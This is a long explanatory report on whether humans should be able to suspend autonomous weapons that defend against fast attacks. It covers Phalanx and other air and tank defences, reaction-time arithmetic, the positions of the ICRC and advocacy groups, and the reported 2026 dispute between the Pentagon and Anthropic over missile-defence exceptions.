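# Should humans be able to suspend autonomous weapons that defend against fast attacks?

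## What it means to suspend an autonomous weapon, and how much time there is

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The United States and other countries have fielded systems with autonomous functions for decades, though Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that political and legal debate often treats such weapons as a thing of the future. Many of these systems defend ships, bases, cities or tanks. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found automatic air defences in the arsenals of at least 89 countries. They exist largely because of time-critical attacks, meaning attacks that leave too little time for a person to assess and approve the response.

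On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. It came within a mile of the American destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire on a target without anyone pulling a trigger. A subsonic missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds. Suppose an officer aboard had concluded, with five seconds left, that the object was a friendly aircraft. Could the officer have stopped the gun, and should the navy have had a duty to make sure the officer could?

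People disagree about whether a human must always be able to stop a weapon that defends against fast attacks, and whether the rule should differ from the one for weapons used to attack. Some would always require a human stop, some would let a fast defence run without one, and some would keep the requirement but loosen it for defence. All of them need to settle what counts as stopping the weapon and how many seconds a person has to do it.

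### Approval, supervision and neither

Human control over a weapon is usually described in terms of a loop. As the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, defines the terms (CNAS, 2015), a human is "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for a person to act before it continues. A human is "on the loop" when the machine does not wait but a person can intervene to stop it, and "out of the loop" when the machine acts and the person cannot intervene. A weapon with a human on the loop is a supervised autonomous weapon, which means someone watches it and can stop it but need not approve each shot. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop.

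Approval and supervision differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or undecided, a weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, while a supervised weapon does.

The label describes a weapon's setting more than the weapon itself. The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II, a sentry gun that detects people by camera and heat, to run the whole sequence alone. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave the gun all three modes. In the strictest mode, an operator has to unlock the gun with a password and then fire it by hand. DODAAM told journalists that every customer at the time had chosen that mode, though the gun still had the hardware to run without a human.

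The phrase "can intervene" also doesn't specify how much time the operator must have. An operator with a working switch is on the loop by definition, whether they have half a second to use it or two minutes.

### Five ways to keep a weapon from firing

The simplest way to suspend an autonomous weapon is to leave it switched off. This gives humans real control, but it can leave a ship without the weapon's protection. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was in standby when two Iraqi missiles struck the ship in 1987. A commander who decides to switch the weapon on can first set advance limits, which are bounds on its targets, area, duration and number of shots.

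Once the weapon is running, a person may be able to veto an engagement, which is one use of force against one target. A veto stops that engagement and leaves the rest of the defence working. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, describes such a control on Phalanx, a manual override that lets the operator "disengage a target". To use a veto well, the operator has to know something about that target.

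A suspension halts all further engagements, but the system stays in place and someone can restart it. A person can order a suspension without identifying the object now on the screen. It may be enough to know that the weapon has just fired at something it should have left alone, or that a rescue helicopter is about to take off. Until the restart, the system provides no defence, even against a real missile that arrives a moment later.

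Whether anyone can abort an interceptor after it is fired depends on the ammunition. Bullets cannot be recalled. Among guided missiles, SIPRI distinguishes those that accept a new target or flight path after launch from "fire-and-forget" missiles that do not. With semi-active homing, a radar on the ground or the ship must illuminate the target all the way, and the missile steers by the reflection, so in principle a crew can take away its guidance by switching the radar off. The missile will still come down somewhere.

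Last, some weapons have automatic stops, built-in limits that halt them without a human decision, such as a time limit, a cap on shots or self-destruction. The land version of Phalanx fires rounds that destroy themselves in flight, as NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* records. This limits where the rounds can land but doesn't stop the gun from firing more. Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles, has a different kind of automatic stop. According to details that SIPRI cites, a Trophy on an unmanned vehicle shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator.

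A weapon can be "suspendable" in one sense but not in another. The crew of a battery of fire-and-forget interceptors can prevent the next launch but cannot call off a missile already on its way. If a gun has a main switch but no override for single targets, its operator can suspend all fire but cannot veto individual targets. A system that halts itself after a set number of shots does so without a human deciding when. If a rule requires "the ability to suspend" without specifying which kind, it could permit or forbid the same gun depending on how it is interpreted.

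Naval gunners need exact terms for different kinds of stop, because a misheard order can endanger the ship. *Standard Phraseology*, an instruction sheet for gunnery officers hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives a separate order for each. After "cease fire", the crew stops firing and keeps tracking the target but drops the firing solution, the calculation of where to aim. After "check fire", they stop firing but keep both the tracking and the solution, ready to start again. "Hold fire" tells them not to open fire, or to stop, while keeping the solution, and is used for targets that nobody has clearly identified or designated. Of these orders, "check fire" is closest to a suspension that is easy to undo, which matters a good deal if a mistaken stop has to be reversed while a missile is closing.

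The same sheet has an order called "silence". Anyone who notices a danger may give it, and all personnel then freeze. This is a sensible safeguard on a gun that people work by hand, but an automatic gun would keep firing after the people froze.

### How Phalanx works

Phalanx is a close-in weapon, a ship's last defence against anything that gets past its longer-range missiles. It has a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radar antennas and their computer on one mount, and has been in service since 1980. The US Navy describes it as the only deployed close-in weapon that can, on its own, search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target, and assess whether it has been destroyed.

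First, a search radar sweeps the surroundings and measures the range, bearing, height and speed of what it finds. The computer then uses simple tests to assess whether each object is a threat. According to SIPRI, it checks whether the object is getting closer, whether its predicted path will hit what the gun protects, and how fast it is going. Phalanx engages only objects within a band of speeds, which the crew can adjust. These tests don't establish what the object is, so a friendly aircraft that flew like a missile could be classed as a threat. Larger air defences often carry equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder to see whether it is friendly, but SIPRI notes that such equipment is uncommon on close-in weapons.

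When an object does pass, the mount swings towards it, and at about 8 km a second antenna with a much narrower view takes over the tracking. In automatic mode, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, the program then picks out the threat, engages it and works out whether it has been destroyed, without the operator. In manual mode, the system does the same until it is time to fire, when it displays a "recommend fire" indication and the operator fires the gun. Current versions fire 75 rounds a second. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer corrects the aim until the rounds hit the target.

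Kill assessment comes next, and then the gun stops firing. The US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists "cease fire" among the functions that the gun performs automatically, so the gun itself ends even an ordinary burst. It then returns to searching, ready for another target, and a suspension would interrupt this readiness.

A person can intervene at several points. Before a target appears, the crew can choose the mode and set the speed band. In manual mode, the weapon waits at "recommend fire" until someone acts. In automatic mode it doesn't wait, and the crew can only use the override, from a panel near the gun or one in the combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the fighting. Militaries publish little about when they use each mode. SIPRI's view that close-in weapons normally run under supervision, without approval for each shot, is only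 an assumption based on their role as a last line of defence.

A stop during a burst also comes too late for the rounds already in the air. Rounds leave the barrels at about 1,100 m/s, so they need at least 1.4 seconds to reach a target 1.5 km away. At 75 rounds a second, a long burst at that range keeps roughly a hundred in the air.

### Area defence, and tanks

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a far larger area. According to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*, its radar can track more than 100 targets at once while also guiding missiles, and a computerised "command and decision" element connects the radar to the ship's weapons. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, says Aegis's automation "minimizes operator dependency". Operators control much of this automation beforehand by entering rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements,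 that trigger automatic actions against any target that meets certain conditions. Setting these advance limits may be the most important human decision in the process, and someone may make it hours before a missile appears. SIPRI reports that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, guards areas on land, and its crews likewise choose between approving each launch and supervising the system. According to SIPRI, the choice depends on the type of threat, how imminent it is and the circumstances of the operation. Crews of such systems usually enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft and mark out zones where it is safe to engage. Missile defences often query transponders too, but a reply can only confirm that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not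 answer might be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder. A human supervisor is supposed to resolve this sort of ambiguity. Because interceptors like these fly much further than bullets, a crew may also have time to reconsider after launch.

Tanks are at the opposite extreme. An active protection system uses sensors and small launchers mounted on an armoured vehicle. The sensors detect an incoming rocket or missile by radar, infrared or ultraviolet, and a computer classifies it by speed and trajectory, much as Phalanx does. The system then fires a blast of shot or a small rocket to destroy the projectile or knock it off course before it hits. SIPRI counted 17 models, the earliest from 1978, all built to detect and fire with complete autonomy because the time is "far too short to allow human authorization or supervision". The crew can still override the system or shut it down.

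Crews may have good reason to switch these systems off. Many of the systems use explosive rounds, and SIPRI records American worries that the rounds could harm civilians and friendly troops nearby. An off switch is useful to a crew with its own infantry walking beside the vehicle, but using it for that reason doesn't involve judging a particular grenade.

### The time budget

How long a ship has depends first on when its radar can see the missile. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away beneath them. From an antenna at height *h* the horizon lies at a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the earth's radius, 6,371 km. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the earth as a third larger than it is. With *h* in metres, the distance then comes to about 4.12√*h* km. A missile at some height of its own is visible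 from further off, so the two horizons add up:

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

For a radar 20 m and a missile 5 m above the water, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. The table assumes that speed, a stationary ship, and a gun with a range of 1.5 km.

| Threat | Distance when first visible | Time to impact | Time until within gun range | Time left once within gun range |
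|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile, 300 m/s | 28 km | 92 s | 87 s | 5 s |
| Supersonic missile, 850 m/s | 28 km | 32 s | 31 s | under 2 s |
| Grenade fired at a tank, 250 m/s | 100 m | 0.4 s | – | – |

A taller mast does not help much, because the distance to the radar horizon grows only with the square root of the radar's height. Raising the radar from 20 m to 30 m adds about 4 km, which gives 14 more seconds against the slower missile and 5 against the faster. A high-flying target can be seen from much farther away. On geometry alone, the same radar could see an airliner at 10,000 m from about 430 km, nearly half an hour away, though the radar's power might well limit it to a shorter range. The shortage of time therefore applies to objects that fly low or start close, not to air defence in general.

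The figures for ships are also best cases, because they assume that the radar detects the missile through the clutter from the waves the instant it clears the horizon. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* puts the time between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute.

People are slow on this scale. In laboratory tests, someone who knows exactly which signal to expect, and has a finger on the button, takes around a fifth to a quarter of a second to press it. The psychologist William Hick showed in 1952 that reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of alternatives to choose from. Drivers who meet an unexpected hazard commonly take between one and one and a half seconds to get a foot to the brake. An officer deciding whether a dot on a screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft must read the track, ask whether anything friendly is in the area and wait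 for the answer over a headset. That probably takes at least ten seconds, though this figure is a guess and probably a low one.

A person may still be able to control a weapon like Phalanx, even though those ten seconds are longer than the missile spends within gun range, which is five seconds if it is subsonic and two if it is supersonic. The officer's time starts when the ship detects the missile, which may be well over a minute before the gun can usefully fire. If the ship detects the missile at the horizon, the officer has time for a considered veto against a subsonic missile, and for one quick exchange against a supersonic one. If detection comes late, there may not be enough time for either. Allowing ten seconds for the decision and 1.5 km for the gun, a person needs to have seen the slower missile by the time it is 4.5 km away and the faster one by 10 km.

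Suppose that, inside those distances, an operator sees the gun open fire on an aircraft by mistake and hits the switch 1.25 seconds later, about as fast as a surprised driver brakes. By then the gun has fired more than 90 rounds, close to a whole normal burst, and the operator has probably failed to save the aircraft. The switch can still prevent the next engagement, so a control that works as a veto at 28 km works only as a suspension at 1.5 km. Even that requires a gap before the next target, and a saturation attack, one with more incoming objects than the operators can assess one by one, may leave none.

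A tank crew has no time to veto the interception of a grenade, because the grenade's whole flight takes 0.4 seconds and a crew member with perfect warning and nothing to decide would need half of that to move a finger. Some automatic systems are also too slow at short range. SIPRI cites a report that a protection system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds, roughly that of an alert human, could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it came from at least 400 m away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond could stop a missile launched from within 10 m. (The 400 m must allow for more than reaction time, since a projectile at 250 m/s covers only 75 m in 300 milliseconds.) The crew can still suspend the system, switching it off when their own infantry come alongside and on again when the infantry have moved away. Tanks that armies already have would therefore meet a rule that required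 only the ability to suspend the system, but requiring a human veto over each engagement would amount to a ban on active protection.

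## The case for always keeping a human able to stop the weapon

The leading organisations that campaign for human control over weapons mean different things by control, but none asks for a human veto on every defensive shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that originated the Geneva Conventions, makes the most specific demands about stopping a weapon. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, want a similar treaty but say much less about how people would stop a weapon.

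### What the Red Cross asks for

In a paper for UN talks, the ICRC (2019) called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for dealing with the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2021) then urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It proposed that other autonomous weapons stay legal, with limits on their targets, duration, area, number of strikes and surroundings, and with rules to ensure "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

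Missile defences would be legal under the ICRC's proposal. The ICRC cites air defences on warships and bases, and active protection on tanks, as autonomous weapons already in use, and notes that a human operator supervises almost all such weapons and can intervene. It is therefore largely asking states to write their forces' current practice into law.

The ICRC has since qualified the demand. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says users must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it "to the maximum extent feasible". Feasible means practically possible, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself automatically. So even the ICRC, which treats a human stop as the normal requirement, does not hold that a human must be able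 to stop every weapon in all circumstances.

The ICRC does try to prevent armies from using speed as an excuse. If a weapon fires too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the user to choose a slower one that allows intervention, provided the slower one is feasible and safer for civilians. This could matter a good deal for a planned strike, but it matters less for a ship with a missile five seconds away, which usually has no slower weapon that would work.

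The fallback also suits some weapons better than others. The ICRC points to a 1907 treaty that required certain sea mines to become harmless once those who laid them had lost control of them. Self-destruction makes sense for a mine or a drone that nobody can reach. For a gun mounted on a ship, the nearest equivalent is probably a timer or a limit on the number of shots, and a timer doesn't protect an airliner that arrives before it runs out.

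The ICRC set out its most recent demands in August, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which responds to a draft text from UN talks. It urged states to keep the draft's requirement of human judgement and control, along with the practical measures attached to it. It also proposed adding two clauses about targets. One would ban weapons that people trigger by their presence. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects such as missiles, tanks and warships, rather than objects that become targets only through their use, purpose or location. An incoming missile is a very clear example. In a campaign paper published the same month, the ICRC (2026) wrote that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

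### How the campaigners have classed missile defences

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". It classed Phalanx, its land version C-RAM, the Israeli rocket defence Iron Dome and the German base defence Mantis as "automatic". It drew on the roboticist Noel Sharkey's distinction between an automatic machine, which carries out a fixed sequence in a structured environment, and an autonomous one, which copes with an open environment. Human Rights Watch thought these defences seemed less dangerous to civilians than other weapons, since they stay in one place and destroy munitions. It still called them a step towards full autonomy and said they "warrant further study".

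Human Rights Watch's main doubt was about the human supervision of these weapons. It quoted the military writer Peter Singer, who said that a C-RAM operator has half a second to override the machine and that few would challenge its judgement. Mantis could open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator monitoring Mantis could also override it.

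This doubt is hard to reconcile with C-RAM's classification as "automatic". Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervisor had so little control that they were effectively out of the loop. A half-second veto looks like a good example of such limited supervision. Applied strictly, the definition would have put C-RAM among the weapons to ban, and only the "automatic" label kept it out. Sharkey's example of an automatic machine was a robot arm painting a car, but C-RAM operated in a very different setting, the sky over a military base in Iraq.

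Human Rights Watch later moved away from the distinction. In 2015 it still called Iron Dome and Phalanx "precursors" of fully autonomous weapons, as Common Dreams (2015) reported. But its *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposed a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, which would include missile defences. The treaty would ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. Its *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) lists Iron Dome and Phalanx among long-standing systems with limited targets, duration, area and surroundings. The organisation says states could base the regulations on components such as "the ability of the operator to intervene".

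Stop Killer Robots emphasizes what the user knows and decides beforehand. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) accepts that an activated weapon may apply force for a period without direct human approval. The weapon must be predictable and reliable, and the user must understand the weapon and its setting and be able to limit where and for how long it operates. An off switch is not on this list of requirements, though the campaign presents the list as incomplete. The campaign's policy page calls for a ban on weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, and on weapons whose mission settings could change during an operation without human approval. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) endorses the UN draft as a basis for negotiation but objects that the draft lacks a ban on weapons that target people.

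Two allied organisations hold similar positions. In *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a commentary on an earlier UN draft, the British organisation Article 36 supports limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and wants a clear requirement that users understand the weapon. Sabeh (2025), in *This is Real Life, Not Science Fiction*, writes for Amnesty International USA that existing missile defences "may not intrinsically lack meaningful human control". She wants states to regulate them so that people can reliably predict what they will do.

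| Who | Veto on every shot | Human able to suspend or shut down | Advance limits | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Not demanded | Yes, as far as feasible | Yes | Yes, where a human stop is not feasible |
| Human Rights Watch | Not demanded | Proposed, as an "ability to intervene" | Proposed | Not specified |
| Stop Killer Robots | Not demanded | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
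| Article 36 | Not demanded | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Sabeh, for Amnesty | Not demanded | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |

The ICRC's "timely intervention" could include a veto where there is time for one. But the ICRC also describes close-in guns and active protection systems as weapons that let a user "cancel or suspend an attack when necessary". For active protection systems on tanks, this is true only if "suspend" means switching the system off between engagements. So the ability to suspend seems enough to satisfy the ICRC where a veto is impossible.

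Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article for military readers, takes a stricter view. It argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that armies may need to run autonomous systems "at human speed". Applied without exceptions, this principle would remove active protection systems from tanks.

### Why advance limits may not be enough

The ICRC argues that even when a commander has limited a weapon's targets, area and hours beforehand, someone still needs to be able to stop it, because circumstances change. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, so a judgement that was sound at activation may be wrong by the time the weapon fires. The risk is greater when the weapon is active for longer, covers a larger area, can make more strikes or operates in busier surroundings.

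A person can receive information that a weapon's sensors cannot pick up. Suppose a battery commander checks the flight schedules at six in the morning and activates the system for a zone where no civilian flights are due. At nine, an airliner with a broken transponder diverts around a storm and heads for the zone. The battery's computer detects an aircraft that does not answer identification signals. An air traffic controller knows it is an airliner and telephones the battery. The person who takes the call can act on it only if they can stop the weapon.

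The crew may also have plenty of time to suspend fire. An airliner flying at 250 m/s that is 40 km from the zone when the controller rings will take 160 seconds to reach it. If missiles are arriving, suspending fire could let some through, but a crew that cannot stop the weapon has no chance to weigh that risk against the danger to the airliner.

Part of the ICRC's argument does not apply to missile defence. One of its concerns is that a target's legal status can change, as when a civilian bus temporarily carries soldiers. A cruise missile in flight doesn't become civilian, but the aircraft nearby and the people underneath can change, and Human Rights Watch noted that even a successful interception can drop fragments on civilians. A careful commander could account for some of this in advance, for instance by programming the weapon to exclude known air lanes. The ICRC replies that advance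 instructions alone are never enough, because the law also obliges attackers to do what they can to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

### A fault that repeats

If a wrong setting makes a program fire on a friendly aircraft, the program will treat the next one the same way, whereas a gunner who had made that mistake would probably hesitate. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier edition of its position paper, lists several things that can go wrong in war. Enemies may hack the weapon or feed its sensors false signals, and it may interact with other weapons, including the enemy's, in ways nobody foresaw.

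Suspending fire too late to save the first victim may still save others. Suppose twelve friendly aircraft return to base 30 seconds apart, and a faulty air-defence battery shoots down each one as it arrives. If the crew need 45 seconds after the first loss to grasp what is happening and suspend fire, they lose two aircraft and save ten. If the aircraft arrive two seconds apart, all twelve are shot down within 22 seconds, before the crew can suspend fire.

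An automatic cap of two engagements would save ten aircraft in both cases, but it would also shut the battery down after two real missiles, with a third on the way. The best argument for a human stop is that a person, unlike a counter, can sometimes tell repeated errors from a real attack. The cap is better for the fastest faults, so someone worried about repeated errors should probably want both.

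### Someone to answer for it

Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the UN talks in March, that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it. In 2012, Human Rights Watch thought it would be difficult, and arguably unfair, to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable for what a fully autonomous weapon did, and nobody can punish a robot. If an air-defense battery shoots down an airliner and the officer on duty had no way to prevent it, she can truthfully say that the decision wasn't hers. But if she had a working stop control and enough warning, she has to explain why she didn't use it.

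This is a good argument for human control but a weaker one for being able to stop the weapon. Whoever activated the battery also had power over the outcome, and the ICRC itself insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and remains accountable for it. An officer who understood the system, set tight limits and could foresee its effects would meet most of the conditions that Stop Killer Robots sets for responsibility.

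A stop control that leaves too little time to use it could even make matters worse, by shifting blame from the people who designed and activated the system to an operator who had half a second to react. Human Rights Watch usefully refuses to count token supervision as supervision. Responsibility is a reason to require a stop control only if people can really use it.

### Where an exemption might lead

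Many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets on their own. According to the ICRC, they could also fire on their own after "a software upgrade or even just a change of doctrine". If states exempted defensive weapons from the rule that a human must be able to stop them, armies and manufacturers would have a reason to call more weapons defensive.

If every autonomous weapon had to have a way for humans to stop it, no one could avoid the requirement by calling a weapon defensive. Defensive weapons can include ones that fire at people, such as sentry guns on a border. Human Rights Watch described one, the SGR-1, which South Korea installed along the Demilitarized Zone for testing in 2010. It could detect a person two miles away by day and needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. Phalanx's range of targets has also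 grown since 1980, and its later versions are also meant to deal with helicopters and small gunboats, which usually have people in them.

The argument works best against an exemption defined by a weapon's purpose. States could instead exempt only weapons that fire at unmanned munitions in flight, which would exclude sentry guns whatever they were called. The ICRC can hardly object that lines drawn by type of target are unworkable, since it proposes one itself. It could still object that the same Phalanx gun, with the same crew, would need a human able to stop it when it fires at boats but not when it fires at missiles.

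### When a halt kills the people being defended

The hardest objection to answer is that people will sometimes stop the weapon when they should not. If an officer suspends a ship's gun because one object looks like a friendly helicopter, the next missile could kill everyone aboard.

The danger of a pause depends on how often missiles arrive. If a ship faces an average of one missile an hour, at random times, the chance that one arrives during a 30-second suspension is less than 1%. In a saturation attack with a missile every ten seconds, about three would arrive during the same pause. An enemy could also try to provoke a halt with decoys that resemble civilian aircraft, or attack the stop mechanism. For instance, jamming the link to an unmanned vehicle would trigger Trophy's automatic stop and leave the vehicle unprotected.

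The ICRC's reply consists mostly of qualifications to its position. It wants users to be able to deactivate a weapon "where appropriate", but that ability does not oblige them to use it during an attack. A commander could order the crew not to stop the weapon while missiles are inbound. Where no human stop is feasible, the ICRC accepts an automatic one, and it does not ask for a shutdown whenever a communications link fails. The backup it describes should deactivate a weapon that no longer serves the purpose it was launched for. The ICRC's other limits would also make dilemmas rarer, because crews have fewer reasons to halt a defence that operates only where there are no civilians.

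Stop Killer Robots can avoid much of the objection because the conditions it lists are about understanding the weapon, predicting what it will do, and limiting where and for how long it operates. But a time limit that expires during an attack leaves the defenders as exposed as a mistaken halt would.

These replies answer the objection that the rule would force crews to disarm themselves under fire. Crews could still stop a sound defence by mistake, since nobody can build a switch that works only when it is right to use it. Anyone who wants a human stop on every defence is assuming that crews will make this mistake less often, or with less harm, than a faulty defence will fire on the wrong target. That assumption looks reasonable for a battery that spends months on watch near civilian air routes, but much weaker for a ship in the few minutes of a saturation attack, when almost everything on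 the screen is a missile.

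## The case for letting a fast defence run without a human stop

The attacker sets the speed of a fast attack. If a rule makes a ship's gun wait for a person before firing at a missile, the delay may kill sailors on the ship without harming the people who launched the missile. The delay doesn't protect friendly aircraft either if the person has too little time to tell one from a missile.

The case for letting a fast defence run without a human stop rests on military necessity, although in law necessity only permits force that the law of armed conflict does not forbid. In its strongest form, the argument is that nobody can veto the interception of a grenade that hits a tank within 0.4 seconds, so an army that insisted on a veto would be choosing no defence over an automatic one that sometimes makes mistakes. This argument doesn't depend on machines having good judgement.

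The defence journalist Osborn (2021), in *Should Properly Programmed AI Take Control Of Fast Moving Battlefield Action?*, applied this reasoning to warships facing several hypersonic missiles, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more. He doubted that a commander would have time even to choose between interceptor missiles, lasers and jamming. He suggested that a network of sensors could compare the attack with scenarios analysed in advance, pick a response within milliseconds and fire. He also quoted Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for defence against drones, who expected swarms of hundreds or even thousands of drones. Pelini said that policy at the time required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". Horowitz points out that the Pentagon's current directive has no such requirement.

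Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that human delays also compound, because each late decision makes the next one more out of date. The title refers to a television comedy in which Lucy has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up, and ends up hiding them in her hat. Hill and Gerras expect officers in the same position to improvise. The officers might approve the computer's recommendations in bundles, accept them without looking, or change the settings without permission so that the computer handles more. The army would then have, at best, a human on the loop, while still claiming to have one in the loop.

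Their main real-world example is Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". This is reasonable evidence that people stop thinking when they have too many decisions to make. It is weaker evidence about missile defence, because Lavender's users were choosing whom to attack, and taking longer to decide would not have let a missile through.

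### Twenty objects in sixty seconds

Suppose twenty objects approach a base, one every three seconds for a minute, and a single operator needs five seconds to check each. The operator can check twelve in that minute, which leaves eight unchecked.

If the weapon is set to need approval for each shot, it doesn't fire at those eight, and they get through to the people on the base. If it is set to fire unless a supervisor vetoes the shot, it fires at all eight, and if one of them is a friendly helicopter, nobody will have looked at it in time to save the people aboard.

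An attacker with enough drones can always overwhelm a defence that relies on checking them one by one, because cheap drones are easier to add than trained operators. If the base added a second operator, the two would have 120 seconds between them, enough for the 100 seconds of checking. But the attacker could then send forty objects, too many for two people to check in time.

A suspension doesn't have this problem, because one decision covers every object. Suppose that 20 seconds into the attack, the operator hears that a rescue helicopter has just taken off, and suspends fire five seconds later. By then eight objects have arrived, and the suspension applies to the other twelve. In the same five seconds, the operator could have checked only one object.

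The pause could also let missiles through, and the operator may well decide that the risk to the helicopter is smaller. But the operator keeps that choice however many objects the enemy sends. An attacker could remove it only by making the whole attack too short for anyone to react, for instance by having all twenty objects arrive within two seconds. Even then, someone could suspend the weapon before it fired at whatever came next.

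### Jamming the stop, and planning around it

An operator on a ship can have a switch wired to the gun, which an enemy would struggle to jam. A remote supervisor usually needs a radio link, and the designers have to decide what the weapon does when that link fails. If it stops, as Trophy does on an unmanned vehicle, the enemy can turn off the defence with a jammer. If it keeps firing, jamming removes the human stop, probably just as the attack begins.

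Hijacking could be worse, because an enemy who forged a valid order to suspend fire could shut down an entire defence with one message, moments before the missiles arrived. Since a suspension covers every target, it would be the most useful order to forge. A weapon that cannot receive such an order would be safe from this kind of forgery.

Even without a stop, the crew would still need to arm the weapon, tell it which aircraft are friendly and update its software. An enemy who could forge those messages might be able to list its own missiles as friendly, so removing the stop would remove one danger but leave the link open to others. Armies can instead protect the stop by encrypting the link, or by using a wired switch wherever people are close enough. They could also make each suspension lapse after, say, 20 seconds unless someone renews it, which would limit the damage from a single forged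 or mistaken order.

An enemy can also exploit a human pause without attacking the link. Suppose a base has one operator, who must approve every shot and needs five seconds for each. An enemy that knows this can send twelve cheap decoys to keep the operator busy for a minute, and time the real missiles to arrive with them. The enemy can plan around this delay because it happens with every shot. A supervised weapon pauses only when someone orders it to, so the enemy would have to provoke a pause, perhaps by flying something that looks like an airliner, and it couldn't be sure that the crew would fall for it.

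### Missile defence in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the US defence department fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms for military customers ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Missile defence became a test case, and the two sides still disagree about what Anthropic said.

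*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported an exchange in early December 2025 between Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the talks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States, and whether Anthropic would refuse to let Claude help stop them, if it could, because of the company's rule on autonomous weapons. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. A spokesman for Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

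In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a defence official gave a similar account, but this version involved an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. The official characterised Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out," which Anthropic also denied.

Michael has since given his own accounts, and they don't fit together neatly:

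- In a declaration quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to one of their red lines.
- On a podcast, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said Anthropic had agreed to an exception for the missile example, and to another for a drone swarm. His complaint was that he couldn't predict everything the military might need over the next 20 years, so "exceptions doesn't work".
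- In a later post, quoted in the online commentary *Anthropic vs DoW 6*, he wrote that Amodei had said, in front of 15 witnesses, that he "would consider an exception" for a missile attack that would kill millions of Americans.

Anthropic's leaders may have talked about a phone call in December and offered a firm exception later. Either way, Michael's podcast account and Anthropic's own agree that the company was willing at some point to exempt missile defence.

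Anthropic didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that even fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as taking humans out of the loop entirely, "may prove critical for our national defense". But he thought that current AI models were too unreliable to power them and that the necessary guardrails did not exist yet. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement".

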